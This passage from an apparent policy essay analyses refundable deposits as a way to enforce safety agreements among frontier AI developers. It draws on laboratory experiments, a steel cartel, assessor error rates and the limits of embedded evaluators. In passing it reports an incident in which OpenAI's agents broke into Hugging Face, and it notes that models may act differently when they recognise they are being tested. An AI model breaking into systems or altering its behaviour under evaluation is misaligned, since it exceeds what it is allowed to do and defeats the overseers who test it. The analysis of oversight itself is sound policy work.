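Enforcement costs can also weaken an agreement. In an earlier experiment without deposits, McEvoy (2008) let coalition members break their commitments and made them pay for enforcement, which reduced total contributions. McEvoy attributes the decline to widespread cheating and to stable coalitions needing more members. In the five-firm example, if enforcement cost each member $1.5 billion, each member of a three-firm agreement would lose $0.5 billion instead of gaining $1 billion, so at least four firms would have to join. A deposit supplies the penalty in advance, but AI developers would still have to pay inspectors. McEvoy also found that contributions rose significantly when the coalition needed every player.

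Deposits may help even when they are too small to make cheating unprofitable. In *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements*, Cherry and McEvoy (2017) tested such "non-deterrent" deposits, as well as agreements whose benefits were uncertain. The agreements remained highly effective under uncertainty, and the researchers concluded that even a small deposit can help players coordinate.

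This conflicts with the one-round theory, in which a deposit of 1 billion dollars in the base table does not stop either firm from cheating, so both forfeit it. The theory assumes that players care only about money. A person who dislikes cheating a cooperative partner is in a stag hunt instead, where a small deposit can provide enough reassurance to cooperate. Some company leaders may feel the same way, but a rival cannot know that in advance. Accepting a deposit of 1 billion dollars from a firm that could gain 4 billion by cheating would be risky, even though smaller deposits worked on people playing for small sums.

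The finding about uncertainty also applies only partly to AI. Players who are all unsure how much an agreement will benefit them may still want to join it. A developer that is confident racing is safe has no such reason to join, and adding a deposit does not change that.

These results would be more convincing if independent researchers had repeated them. *Providing global public goods using monetary deposits*, a 2025 article listed in CitEc's profile of David M. McEvoy, combines theory and experiments, but Cherry and McEvoy are two of its four authors.

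### Deposits between two people

A deposit can make people more trusting without making the depositor more trustworthy. Servátka, Tucker and Vadovič (2009), in *Does giving a deposit increase trust and trustworthiness?*, studied this using a trust game with 206 participants, mostly students, at a New Zealand university. An investor and a trustee each started with $10. The investor could send any part of their $10 to the trustee, the experimenter tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to send back. In one version, the trustee could first give all of their own $10 to the investor as a deposit, which the investor kept whatever happened next.

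Of 34 trustees, 26 gave the deposit. The investors who received it sent 7.31 dollars on average, compared with 4.73 dollars in a group where investors started with 20 dollars and trustees with nothing. The difference was statistically significant, so the deposit seems to have increased trust beyond any effect of the investors' extra money. But the trustees who had given deposits returned only 3.58 dollars on average, and at least half of them returned nothing. The researchers found no evidence that giving a deposit changed how much trustees returned.

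The trustees who gave a deposit did not profit from it either. They earned $18 on average, compared with $19 for trustees who refused to and $21.80 for trustees in the ordinary game, although neither difference was statistically significant. The numbers are small, with only eight trustees refusing, and the experiment tested only one deposit size.

The theory explains why these trustees did not become more honest. They had already given the money away and could not get it back by behaving well, so the gift did not change what they gained by cheating. Similarly, an AI developer that donated $1 billion to a safety fund might persuade a rival to slow down, but it would still gain $4 billion by going fast.

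An experiment by Bracht and Feltovich, summarised by Servátka and colleagues, comes closer to the proposed scheme. The trustee put money into escrow and got it back if the investor sent nothing or if the trustee shared the proceeds. A trustee who kept everything forfeited the deposit, but the investor did not receive it. How well this worked depended on the size of the deposit. It depended much less on whether the trustee chose the amount or the experimenter imposed it, which suggests that a regulator could require deposits without making them less effective. But only the trustee could cheat in this game, whereas either of two AI developers could.

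The same paper describes an experiment by James Andreoni in which sellers could promise dissatisfied buyers a refund. When the promise was not binding, which is the problem escrow addresses, only 17 per cent of sellers honoured it, and buyers trusted them much less than when the refund was compulsory.

### Offers to pay a rival

In Andreoni and Varian's 1999 test of the compensation mechanism, the offers increased cooperation, but the players' taste for cooperation and fairness also seemed to affect how they responded to the payments. It is therefore hard to tell how the mechanism would work between two companies that care mainly about profit.

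In an experiment published in 2007, Charness, Frechette and Qin tested the same mechanism in games where offers large enough to support cooperation still left two equilibria, one in which both players cooperate and one in which neither does. The base table would also have these two equilibria if T were 7 billion dollars instead of 10 billion and each firm offered the other 1.5 billion. Players cooperated much more often when they could make payments, and were most likely to cooperate when the two offers were equal. Unequal offers led to more cooperation when they narrowed the gap between the players' final earnings than when they widened it.

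In the earlier example where mutual safety earned firm A far more than firm B, A's payment to B also narrowed the gap between them. That last result suggests that such a payment is more likely to hold than one that widens the gap, even if both satisfy the theory. However, AI developers could easily disagree about which payment is fair because, unlike the players in the laboratory, they don't know exactly what each of them stands to earn.

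Payments have also encouraged cooperation in experiments modelled on climate policy. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2021) combined behavioural experiments with game theory to study the financial mechanisms in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. They found that financial incentives increased emission cuts and overall welfare. Such incentives can come from a common fund as well as from a competitor, so the result is stronger evidence for conditional payments in general than for an exchange of promises between rivals.

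### A simulated AI race between people

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment on a race without deposits or side payments. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 units more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, or half that in a tie, but the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

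Each round on its own is a deadlock, but the complete race can be a different game. The table shows a player's expected earnings, in units, under the experiment's rules in a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe choice against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
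| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At the two higher levels of risk, both players do much better if both are always safe than if both are always unsafe. But one unsafe choice against a safe rival turns a tie into a win, so each is tempted to cheat a little. A deposit could remove this temptation. At the 60 per cent level, it would have to exceed about 44 units (103 minus 59). The researchers call for further experiments on commitment and monitoring, and a deposit would be simple to test.

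Without deposits, people chose the unsafe option after the first round 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both higher risk levels. This difference is statistically significant, but the groups differed in more than the risk they faced. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and about 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent.

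A player's choice depended more clearly on the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round, after allowing for the players' positions and first choices. If companies react in the same way, preventing one breach could also prevent others made in response. That is a reason to collect deposits before the race intensifies, when one impatient firm could still lead the others to breach.

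The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen the safe option, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to the unsafe one. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe rival, the estimated effect was reversed, with leaders more likely to choose the unsafe option again.

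A player's position in the race also depends partly on earlier choices, since players get ahead by being unsafe. A better test would give one player a head start at random. Until someone runs that test, the argument for asking a lagging firm for a larger deposit has to be based on what that firm could gain by cheating, not on a supposed tendency of lagging firms to take risks.

### Language models in the same race

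Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race, again without deposits. They compared seven models with the human participants over the first five rounds. People chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 per cent for Google's three Gemini models. The models' choices in a game are not evidence of how cautious their developers are.

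Being behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe in 20 per cent of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as inclined to take risks, it chose unsafe more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). The researchers suspect this happened because players that often chose unsafe had moved into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe about 85 per cent of the time in every position unless the prompt described an executive's attitude to risk.

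Changing that description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking version raised the share of unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The experimenters had measured the human participants' attitudes to risk beforehand, using a choice of gambles, and these had almost no relationship with how often the participants made unsafe choices. A language model told to act as a reckless executive is therefore a poor substitute for a person who likes risk, and an even worse one for a company.

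The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested how well a separate small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood it. The model recalled the rules correctly in 97 per cent of its answers, but it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race in only 22 per cent and calculated expected earnings correctly in 17 per cent. The seven models in the main comparison may be better at this, but a plausible series of moves doesn't show that they are. Before testing deposits on language models, researchers would have to check that the models can work out when they would lose a deposit.

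### From small stakes to large ones

Participants in these experiments could earn only small sums. In the New Zealand study, they earned about 16 New Zealand dollars on average for a 50-minute session, and in the human AI race, the bonus could not exceed £5. By comparison, the temptation gain in the base table is 4 billion dollars.

In theory, only the size of the deposit relative to the gain from cheating matters, not the absolute sums. But people also care about fairness and about how they see themselves, and these motives influence them more when acting on them costs a dollar than when it costs billions. Students' cooperation for small stakes is therefore weak evidence that companies would cooperate for large ones. Deposits too small to make cheating unprofitable have still worked in experiments, but those results are an especially doubtful guide to how AI firms would behave.

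Failures in the laboratory are harder to dismiss, because some trustees kept the money after giving a deposit even though they had little to gain. A company under pressure from investors might find it even easier to break an agreement. But most of the trustees were strangers who would not meet again under the same conditions. AI developers have reasons to behave well that those trustees lacked, since they know each other, can talk before they decide, and expect to deal with each other again with each new model.

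Firms also have lawyers and analysts who can study an agreement for months, which should bring their choices closer to what the theory predicts than those of a student who has just heard the instructions. That would help a well-designed scheme, because the firms would understand that cheating would leave them worse off, but they would also find the loophole in a badly designed one.

Enforcement is the least realistic part of the laboratory experiments. The experimenter sees every choice, never misjudges one and can be trusted to return the money, so the experiments on deposits show what happens when a scheme already has a competent custodian and reliable evidence. McEvoy's 2013 analysis of deposits covers imperfect monitoring, but it is theoretical.

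### Steelmakers who agreed to fine themselves

Cartels provide a test with real companies and large sums. Cartel members agree to restrict production so that prices stay high. Each then has a reason to produce more than its share, just as each AI developer has a reason to go fast while the others proceed safely.

The International Steel Cartel, formed in 1926 by steelmakers from Germany, France, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Saar, tried to discourage cheating by charging its members. Each national group had a quota and paid into a common fund according to how much steel it produced. A group that exceeded its quota owed an additional charge on every extra ton, while one that fell short received compensation. The cartel thus penalized cheating and compensated those who held back, as in the version of the deposit scheme where a forfeited deposit goes to the safe rival.

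The charges did not keep production within the quotas. German steelmakers, whose home market was growing, repeatedly exceeded theirs and paid most of the charges, because the extra steel was worth more to them than the charge on it. They also pressed the other members to reduce the charges, with some success. The cartel broke down in the early 1930s as demand for steel collapsed in the Depression. Its members formed a new cartel in 1933, this time to control exports, and it lasted until the Second World War.

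The German case fits the condition that a deposit must exceed the gain from cheating, and it shows how that condition can fail after an agreement begins. The charge was high enough when the firms signed but became too low when German demand grew. The profit from racing ahead in AI could change much faster than the profit from an extra ton of steel.

Other cartels have had trouble for similar reasons. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), a review of the research, the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow concluded that cheating sometimes breaks up a cartel, but that new competitors and changing economic conditions are greater problems. A deposit can deter members from cheating, but it doesn't address those other problems.

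Steel was also easy to police in one respect, because inspectors could count the tons. A steelmaker that exceeded its quota by 5 per cent could pay a fine on exactly that amount. There is no comparable measure of how badly an AI developer has carried out its safety tests, and its rivals may not learn of the failure until an accident happens. The steel cartel had difficulties even though its members could measure a breach, so AI developers should expect at least as much trouble setting and enforcing a penalty.

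The renegotiation of the German charges suggests another weakness, which is that even a custodian that applies a forfeiture rule strictly may be unable to stop the members from agreeing to change it. The member with the most to gain from cheating is often the one the others most need to keep, so it can demand a smaller penalty. AI developers could require unanimous consent for any reduction in the deposits, but a leading firm could still threaten to leave at the end of its notice period unless the others agreed to a reduction.

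## What must be verified before a deposit is returned or forfeited?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the custodian always knows which firms kept the agreement. A real assessor will overlook some breaches and accuse some firms that did nothing wrong. These mistakes raise the deposit that firms must post, and if they are too frequent, no deposit will work.

### How mistakes raise the deposit

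Let q be the detection rate, the chance that the assessor finds a breach when a firm has gone fast. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the assessor wrongly finds a safe firm in breach. With a deposit of D, a fast firm expects to lose qD and a safe firm expects to lose fD. If its rival is safe, firm A earns R − fD by being safe and T − qD by being fast. Being safe is therefore worthwhile only if:

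D ≥ (T − R) / (q − f)

If its rival is fast, P − S replaces T − R in the formula, which gives a smaller figure in the base table. The table below shows, in billions of dollars, the effect of different error rates when both firms are safe.

| Detection rate (q) | False-alarm rate (f) | Deposit needed | Expected loss of a safe firm | Profit of a safe firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
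| 0.6 | 0.05 | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | −6 |

With the error rates in the last row, a firm that cheats is only slightly more likely to lose its deposit than one that doesn't. A deposit of 40 billion dollars would remove the temptation to cheat, but a safe firm would expect to lose 12 billion of it to wrongful forfeiture. Both firms would therefore rather race and earn 3 billion each.

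A firm gains from joining only if R − fD is at least P. Putting the smallest deposit that works into this condition gives a general limit:

q / f ≥ (T − P) / (R − P)

In the base table the right-hand side is 7/3, so a cheating firm must be at least two and a third times as likely to lose its deposit as a safe firm. A larger deposit doesn't remove this requirement, because it also increases what safe firms lose when their deposits are wrongly forfeited.

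The limit assumes that wrongly forfeited money benefits neither firm. If each firm's forfeited deposit went to the other, their expected losses and gains would cancel out, and in theory the limit would disappear. But few boards would accept this arrangement, because with the error rates in the last row, each safe firm would have a 21 per cent chance of losing 40 billion dollars to its rival and the same chance of winning 40 billion, if the errors were independent.

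If several assessors had to agree, they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more breaches. Suppose three independent assessors each had the error rates in the last row, and all three had to find a breach before a firm forfeited its deposit. The ratio of q to f would rise from 1.33 to 2.37, just above the limit, and the deposit would have to be 108 billion dollars.

Mistakes also accumulate over many rounds. If f is 5 per cent a round and two firms stay safe for ten rounds, there is a 64 per cent chance that the assessor wrongly finds at least one breach. Under the rule in *Refundable Deposits*, one such mistake would set off a race lasting until the end of the game. Because assessors can be wrong, a finding of breach should cost a firm money but not end the agreement.

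### Choosing a trigger

The error rates depend heavily on the trigger, the observable fact that counts as a breach. Outsiders can check some facts easily, but those may have little to do with the danger. The table compares five possible triggers ("compute" means computing power).

| Commitment | What an outsider could check | What the outsider would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on training compute | Chips, power use and computing records | Better algorithms and data |
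| A limit on the share of compute spent on research | How the firm divides up its compute | Whether "safety" work also makes models more capable |
| An earliest release date | The public launch | Models in use inside the firm |
| A completed evaluation | An assessor's signed report | Weak tests, and harm done before the tests |
| A staffing pledge | Payroll and job descriptions | What people actually do, and research done by AI |

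A compute cap is probably the easiest of these limits on development to check, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the same amount of compute trains a more capable model each year as algorithms and data improve. If the compute needed for a given result halved every year, then in three years a firm could stay under the cap and build a model that would take eight times as much compute today. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well, but inspectors would have to police that partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

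This blind spot may already be large. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's research in 2026. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a custodian that looked only at training compute would have missed it. The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method METR used.

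A limit on research compute targets algorithmic progress more directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. Most research mixes safety and capabilities, so an auditor would struggle to classify a project as one or the other. The proposed solution is to make companies publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that a company that used this compute to improve its models would also help its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing the company's real systems if they had to publish the code, which would make their work less useful.

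The same proposal would let companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself, and this rule would address that cause. An auditor would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Even under this rule, people could discover better algorithms without AI.

Anyone can see whether a company has released a product early, but a release date does not limit what the company does beforehand. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026 and that its staff used such models in their research. Testing the finished model can also miss problems that arose earlier. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues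 that such tests could not have caught the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested.

A staffing pledge, such as keeping a quarter of researchers on safety, is easy to check against payroll records. It will mean less as AI does more of the research, because a firm could keep every promised employee on safety while using its models for capabilities research.

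The parties could instead agree on a capability threshold, such as a score on a set of tests of AI research skill. This would account for algorithmic progress because it measures what a model can do, however the firm achieved it. But Anthropic has set such thresholds for itself, and they have proved hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR also thought Anthropic had crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive internal data. A threshold is too vague to decide who loses billions of dollars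 if an assessor with that much access can say only that a breach is plausible.

For the agreement in the base table, the most workable trigger for forfeiture is probably that a firm has started a training run above a stated size without an assessor's certificate that it completed the required tests. Computing records can establish the size of the run, and the certificate either exists or it doesn't. The AI Futures Project similarly considers compute limits more "black-and-white" than an assessor's judgment of risk. The assessor would still have to judge whether the tests were good enough, but before the run began, so a disagreement would delay the run instead of costing the firm its deposit. This trigger would miss algorithmic progress between runs.

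### What outsiders can see in 2026

Some outside researchers already work inside AI companies as embedded evaluators. METR's first long assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny reports that the evaluators held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

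In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six-member team has office space and company computers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. The team still can't see model architecture, the internal design of the models, which could hide some of the algorithmic progress that a compute cap would miss.

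OpenAI has been more restrictive. In November it announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The fourth, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

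Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI selects which staff Apollo Research may interview and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, according to a researcher quoted in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a copy of an NPR report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

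Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presents them as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which requires less than Altman promised. If Altman had backed his promise with a deposit, the custodian would now have to decide whether OpenAI had kept it. A contract would need to specify which systems an assessor may inspect, which staff it may question and how soon the company must respond.

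Access alone doesn't guarantee detection. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's agents. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI to analyse it. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team was examining a known incident, and an assessor looking for a breach that a firm wants to hide would have a harder job. Nobody has measured q or f for this kind of assessor, so the 60 and 5 per cent assumed above may be too optimistic.

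These evaluators also look for dangerous behaviour by models, so a deposit scheme would have to give them the second job of checking whether companies had broken their agreements. There is some precedent for rivals accepting the same assessor. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The companies took part voluntarily and had no deposits at stake.

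Compute accounting is only partly in place. The companies keep records, and METR has seen some of Anthropic's, but one review of internal data is not a regular audit. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, auditors with extensive access would check how each company divides its compute and whether work described as serving customers actually serves them. Firms could try to evade a limit by moving work to contractors or affiliates, so the agreement would have to cover those too.

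Chip-level reporting remains largely a proposal. Scher and colleagues want governments to locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor whether their owners are training new models or running old ones. The AI Futures Project recommends developing network taps, which would record data moving between machines, and software proofs that could confirm how a company used its computers without revealing everything else. It considers auditors sufficient for American companies and hardware checks necessary mainly between states, which could tamper with equipment more effectively than companies could. Competing developers could therefore start with auditors, though they would have to accept that auditors might miss something.

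Whistleblowers can reveal intentions and informal decisions that don't appear in computing records. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees from retaliation when they raise concerns in good faith. OpenAI also has an anonymous reporting line and recognises its employees' right to report to government agencies. A private custodian is not a government agency, so a deposit agreement would need to give employees a separate right to contact its assessor.

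A dispute at OpenAI shows why employees might hesitate to report a breach. The company dismissed three employees in October for violating its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. AIWI, an organisation that advises AI employees on raising concerns, cites research finding that people who reported problems internally account for more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier, because most whistleblowers may start there. But an assessor can't rely on employees to report a breach if they fear losing their jobs.

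### Who decides a disputed case?

The assessor who investigates a firm should not also decide whether it loses its deposit. Someone who has spent weeks building a case may find it hard to admit that the evidence is weak. The firms could agree in advance on a panel to hear disputes, and the custodian would carry out the panel's decision. (Whether the custodian can be trusted to do so is a separate problem.) Using the same panel for every firm would make it less likely that one faced a stricter standard than its rivals.

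Independence is hard to secure in such a small field. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But it has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with. All members of a deposit scheme could pay into a common fund for assessors, so that no firm could punish an unwelcome finding by ending a contract.

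The panel would also have to keep secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said publishing the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In a dispute over a deposit, the panel would need to see the full evidence while the rival saw only a summary, so the rival would have to trust a decision it couldn't check.

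Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research's explanation that, under OpenAI's terms, it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report a refusal to confirm. Under a similar rule, a panel could not base a decision on an employee's testimony alone if the accused firm refused to confirm it. The deposit contract should let the panel hear such testimony in private.

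The panel also needs a standard of proof. A demanding standard protects innocent firms but lets more guilty ones escape. The table shows three illustrative standards applied to the base table, in billions of dollars.

| Standard of proof | q | f | Deposit needed | Expected loss of a safe firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.05 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| High | 0.4 | 0.005 | 10.1 | 0.05 |

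At the discount factor used earlier, tying up a deposit for one round costs a firm about 5 per cent of the deposit. Adding expected wrongful losses brings the total cost to about 1.7 billion dollars under the low standard of proof, 0.7 billion under the medium and 0.6 billion under the high. Firms should therefore prefer the high standard if they can afford the larger deposit. A guilty firm would escape more often, but the larger penalty would make up for that.

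If the depositor had the burden of proof, as in Gerber and Wichardt's scheme, an AI developer could not protect its deposit by hiding records. But a safe firm could lose its deposit because it kept poor records or had a legal reason to withhold them. As a compromise, the firm could be required to prove simple facts, such as the size of a training run, and the assessor to prove anything that depends on judgment.

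The forfeiture rule doesn't have to take the whole deposit for every breach. With the medium standard of proof, a penalty of just over $0.9 billion would deter a firm from skipping a single test to gain $0.5 billion, compared with $7.3 billion to deter it from abandoning the agreement completely. If any breach forfeited the whole deposit, a firm that missed one test by accident and expected the assessor to find out would have nothing more to lose by skipping the rest. Graded penalties would give it a reason to run the remaining tests. They would also reduce a firm's losses from false alarms about minor breaches, and a panel may be more willing to impose a penalty that fits the breach. But the firms would have to agree on a penalty for each kind of breach before they knew how profitable it would be.

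When forfeited deposits go to rivals, the reward for a false accusation depends on how far it sways the panel. Suppose B is safe and has deposited 7.3 billion dollars, and an accusation by A would raise the chance of a wrongful finding from 5 to 15 per cent. The accusation would be worth about 0.7 billion dollars to A. If both firms always accused each other, and the accusations did not improve detection, the required deposit would rise to 8.9 billion dollars.

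One remedy is to make the accuser stake its own money and lose it if the panel clears the other firm. In this example, a stake of about 0.9 billion dollars would make the false accusation unprofitable. An honest accusation could still be profitable. If A had evidence that raised the chance of catching a real breach from 60 to 80 per cent, it would expect to gain 1.5 billion from B's deposit and lose about 0.2 billion of its stake. But a firm usually sees little of what happens inside its rival, so a large stake might discourage it from reporting well-founded suspicions. The firm could instead report them confidentially to the assessor, with no stake and no claim to the deposit.

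Even if forfeited deposits went to charity, a firm might accuse a rival, hoping that an investigation would slow the rival down. Wrongful forfeitures would also be a net loss to the two firms, so the limit on q / f would apply again.

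## How large would the deposits of frontier AI firms have to be?

A deposit has to outweigh what a firm would gain by breaking its commitment, so more demanding commitments need larger deposits. The parties would estimate this temptation gain in dollars, divide it by q − f to find the minimum deposit, and compare that with what each firm could post. The examples here use the medium standard of proof from the previous section, where q is 60 per cent and f is 5 per cent, so q − f is 0.55. Nobody has measured the temptation gain of a real AI developer, so the gains below are illustrative.

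### A broad commitment and a narrow one

Suppose the leading developers agree to slow their research, and one of them could raise its chance of winning a 1 trillion dollar prize by 5 percentage points by breaking the agreement. The prize represents the future profits of whichever firm ends up leading the industry. The temptation gain is 5 per cent of 1 trillion, or 50 billion dollars, so the deposit must be at least 50 / 0.55, or about 91 billion dollars.

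Suppose the firms agree only to delay the release of a finished model by one month. If a firm could earn an extra 2 billion dollars by releasing early, it would have to deposit about 3.6 billion.

Each firm also loses the use of its money while the custodian holds it. The table includes this cost at 11 per cent a year, the discount rate used earlier for repeated races, plus the expected cost of one wrongful finding. All figures are in billions of dollars.

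| | Broad slowdown | One-month release delay |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation gain | 50 | 2 |
| Deposit | 91 | 3.6 |
| Cost of tying up the deposit for a year | 10 | 0.4 |
| Expected loss of a safe firm per assessment | 4.5 | 0.2 |

If the custodian invested the money safely and passed on 4 per cent interest, the yearly cost of the larger deposit would fall to about 6.4 billion dollars. The smaller deposit might be locked up for only three months, which would cost about 0.1 billion dollars before counting any interest.

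Basing the deposit on the harm from a disaster would usually make it larger. For disasters that fall short of ending humanity, Tan suggests a collateral target equal to the liability mentioned earlier, which is twice the cost of a disaster to one player. If an accident would cost each firm 200 billion dollars, the target would be 400 billion. Tan's liability is due only after a disaster, whereas a developer would forfeit its deposit for the breach itself, which an assessor may find before anything goes wrong. Both arrangements secure money in advance, which is an advantage over an ordinary lawsuit because, as Tan points out, nobody could collect more than the posted collateral after a catastrophe large enough to destroy the courts.

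### What the companies could afford

The narrow deposit of 3.6 billion dollars looks affordable. Axios reported in September 2026, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to 70 billion dollars. Reuters reported in August, from one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed 65 billion by the end of July. If those figures are right, the deposit is less than three weeks' revenue for either company.

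The broad deposit is more than a year's revenue for each company, and neither could put all of its revenue toward a deposit because both spend heavily on computing power. OpenAI would probably have to raise the money from investors. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least 30 billion dollars at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion, up from 852 billion in March. Raising a deposit of 91 billion would take about three funding rounds of 30 billion, or the sale of 6.5 per cent of the company at that valuation.

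Google could fund the deposit more easily. Its parent company, Alphabet, planned about 200 billion dollars of capital investment in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, so it could raise the money by postponing less than half of that investment. A scheme that accepted only cash would therefore favour developers with other profitable businesses.

The valuations also suggest that 1 trillion dollars may be too low a figure for the prize. Investors who would pay 1.4 trillion for a company that might still lose the race presumably expect the winner to be worth more. With a prize of 3 trillion, the broad deposit would rise to about 273 billion.

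### What a lead is worth

The 5 percentage points in the first example depend on how much a lead helps a firm win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives one model of this. In it, three laboratories compete through a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research. A laboratory that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the profits of all three.

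In the main scenario, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The table applies this to three evenly matched laboratories and a $1 trillion prize.

| Lead gained by cheating | Added chance of winning (percentage points) | Temptation gain (billions) | Deposit (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 | 17 | 31 |
| 3 months | 5.2 | 52 | 94 |
| 6 months | 10.6 | 106 | 193 |
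| 12 months | 21.8 | 218 | 397 |

A gain of 5 percentage points thus corresponds to a lead of about three months. The table leaves out the benefit of earning profits sooner, which would raise the required deposit, and the extra danger to the cheat itself, which would lower it. It also assumes that the cheat keeps its lead after the breach ends. On these figures, an assessor who stopped a breach after one month instead of six would cut the required deposit by more than 160 billion dollars.

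Gan chose the value of a lead so that the laboratories in the model would race at an assumed speed, with half their computing power going to research. The value is not based on market data. If a lead were worth twice as much, three months would be worth what the table gives for six.

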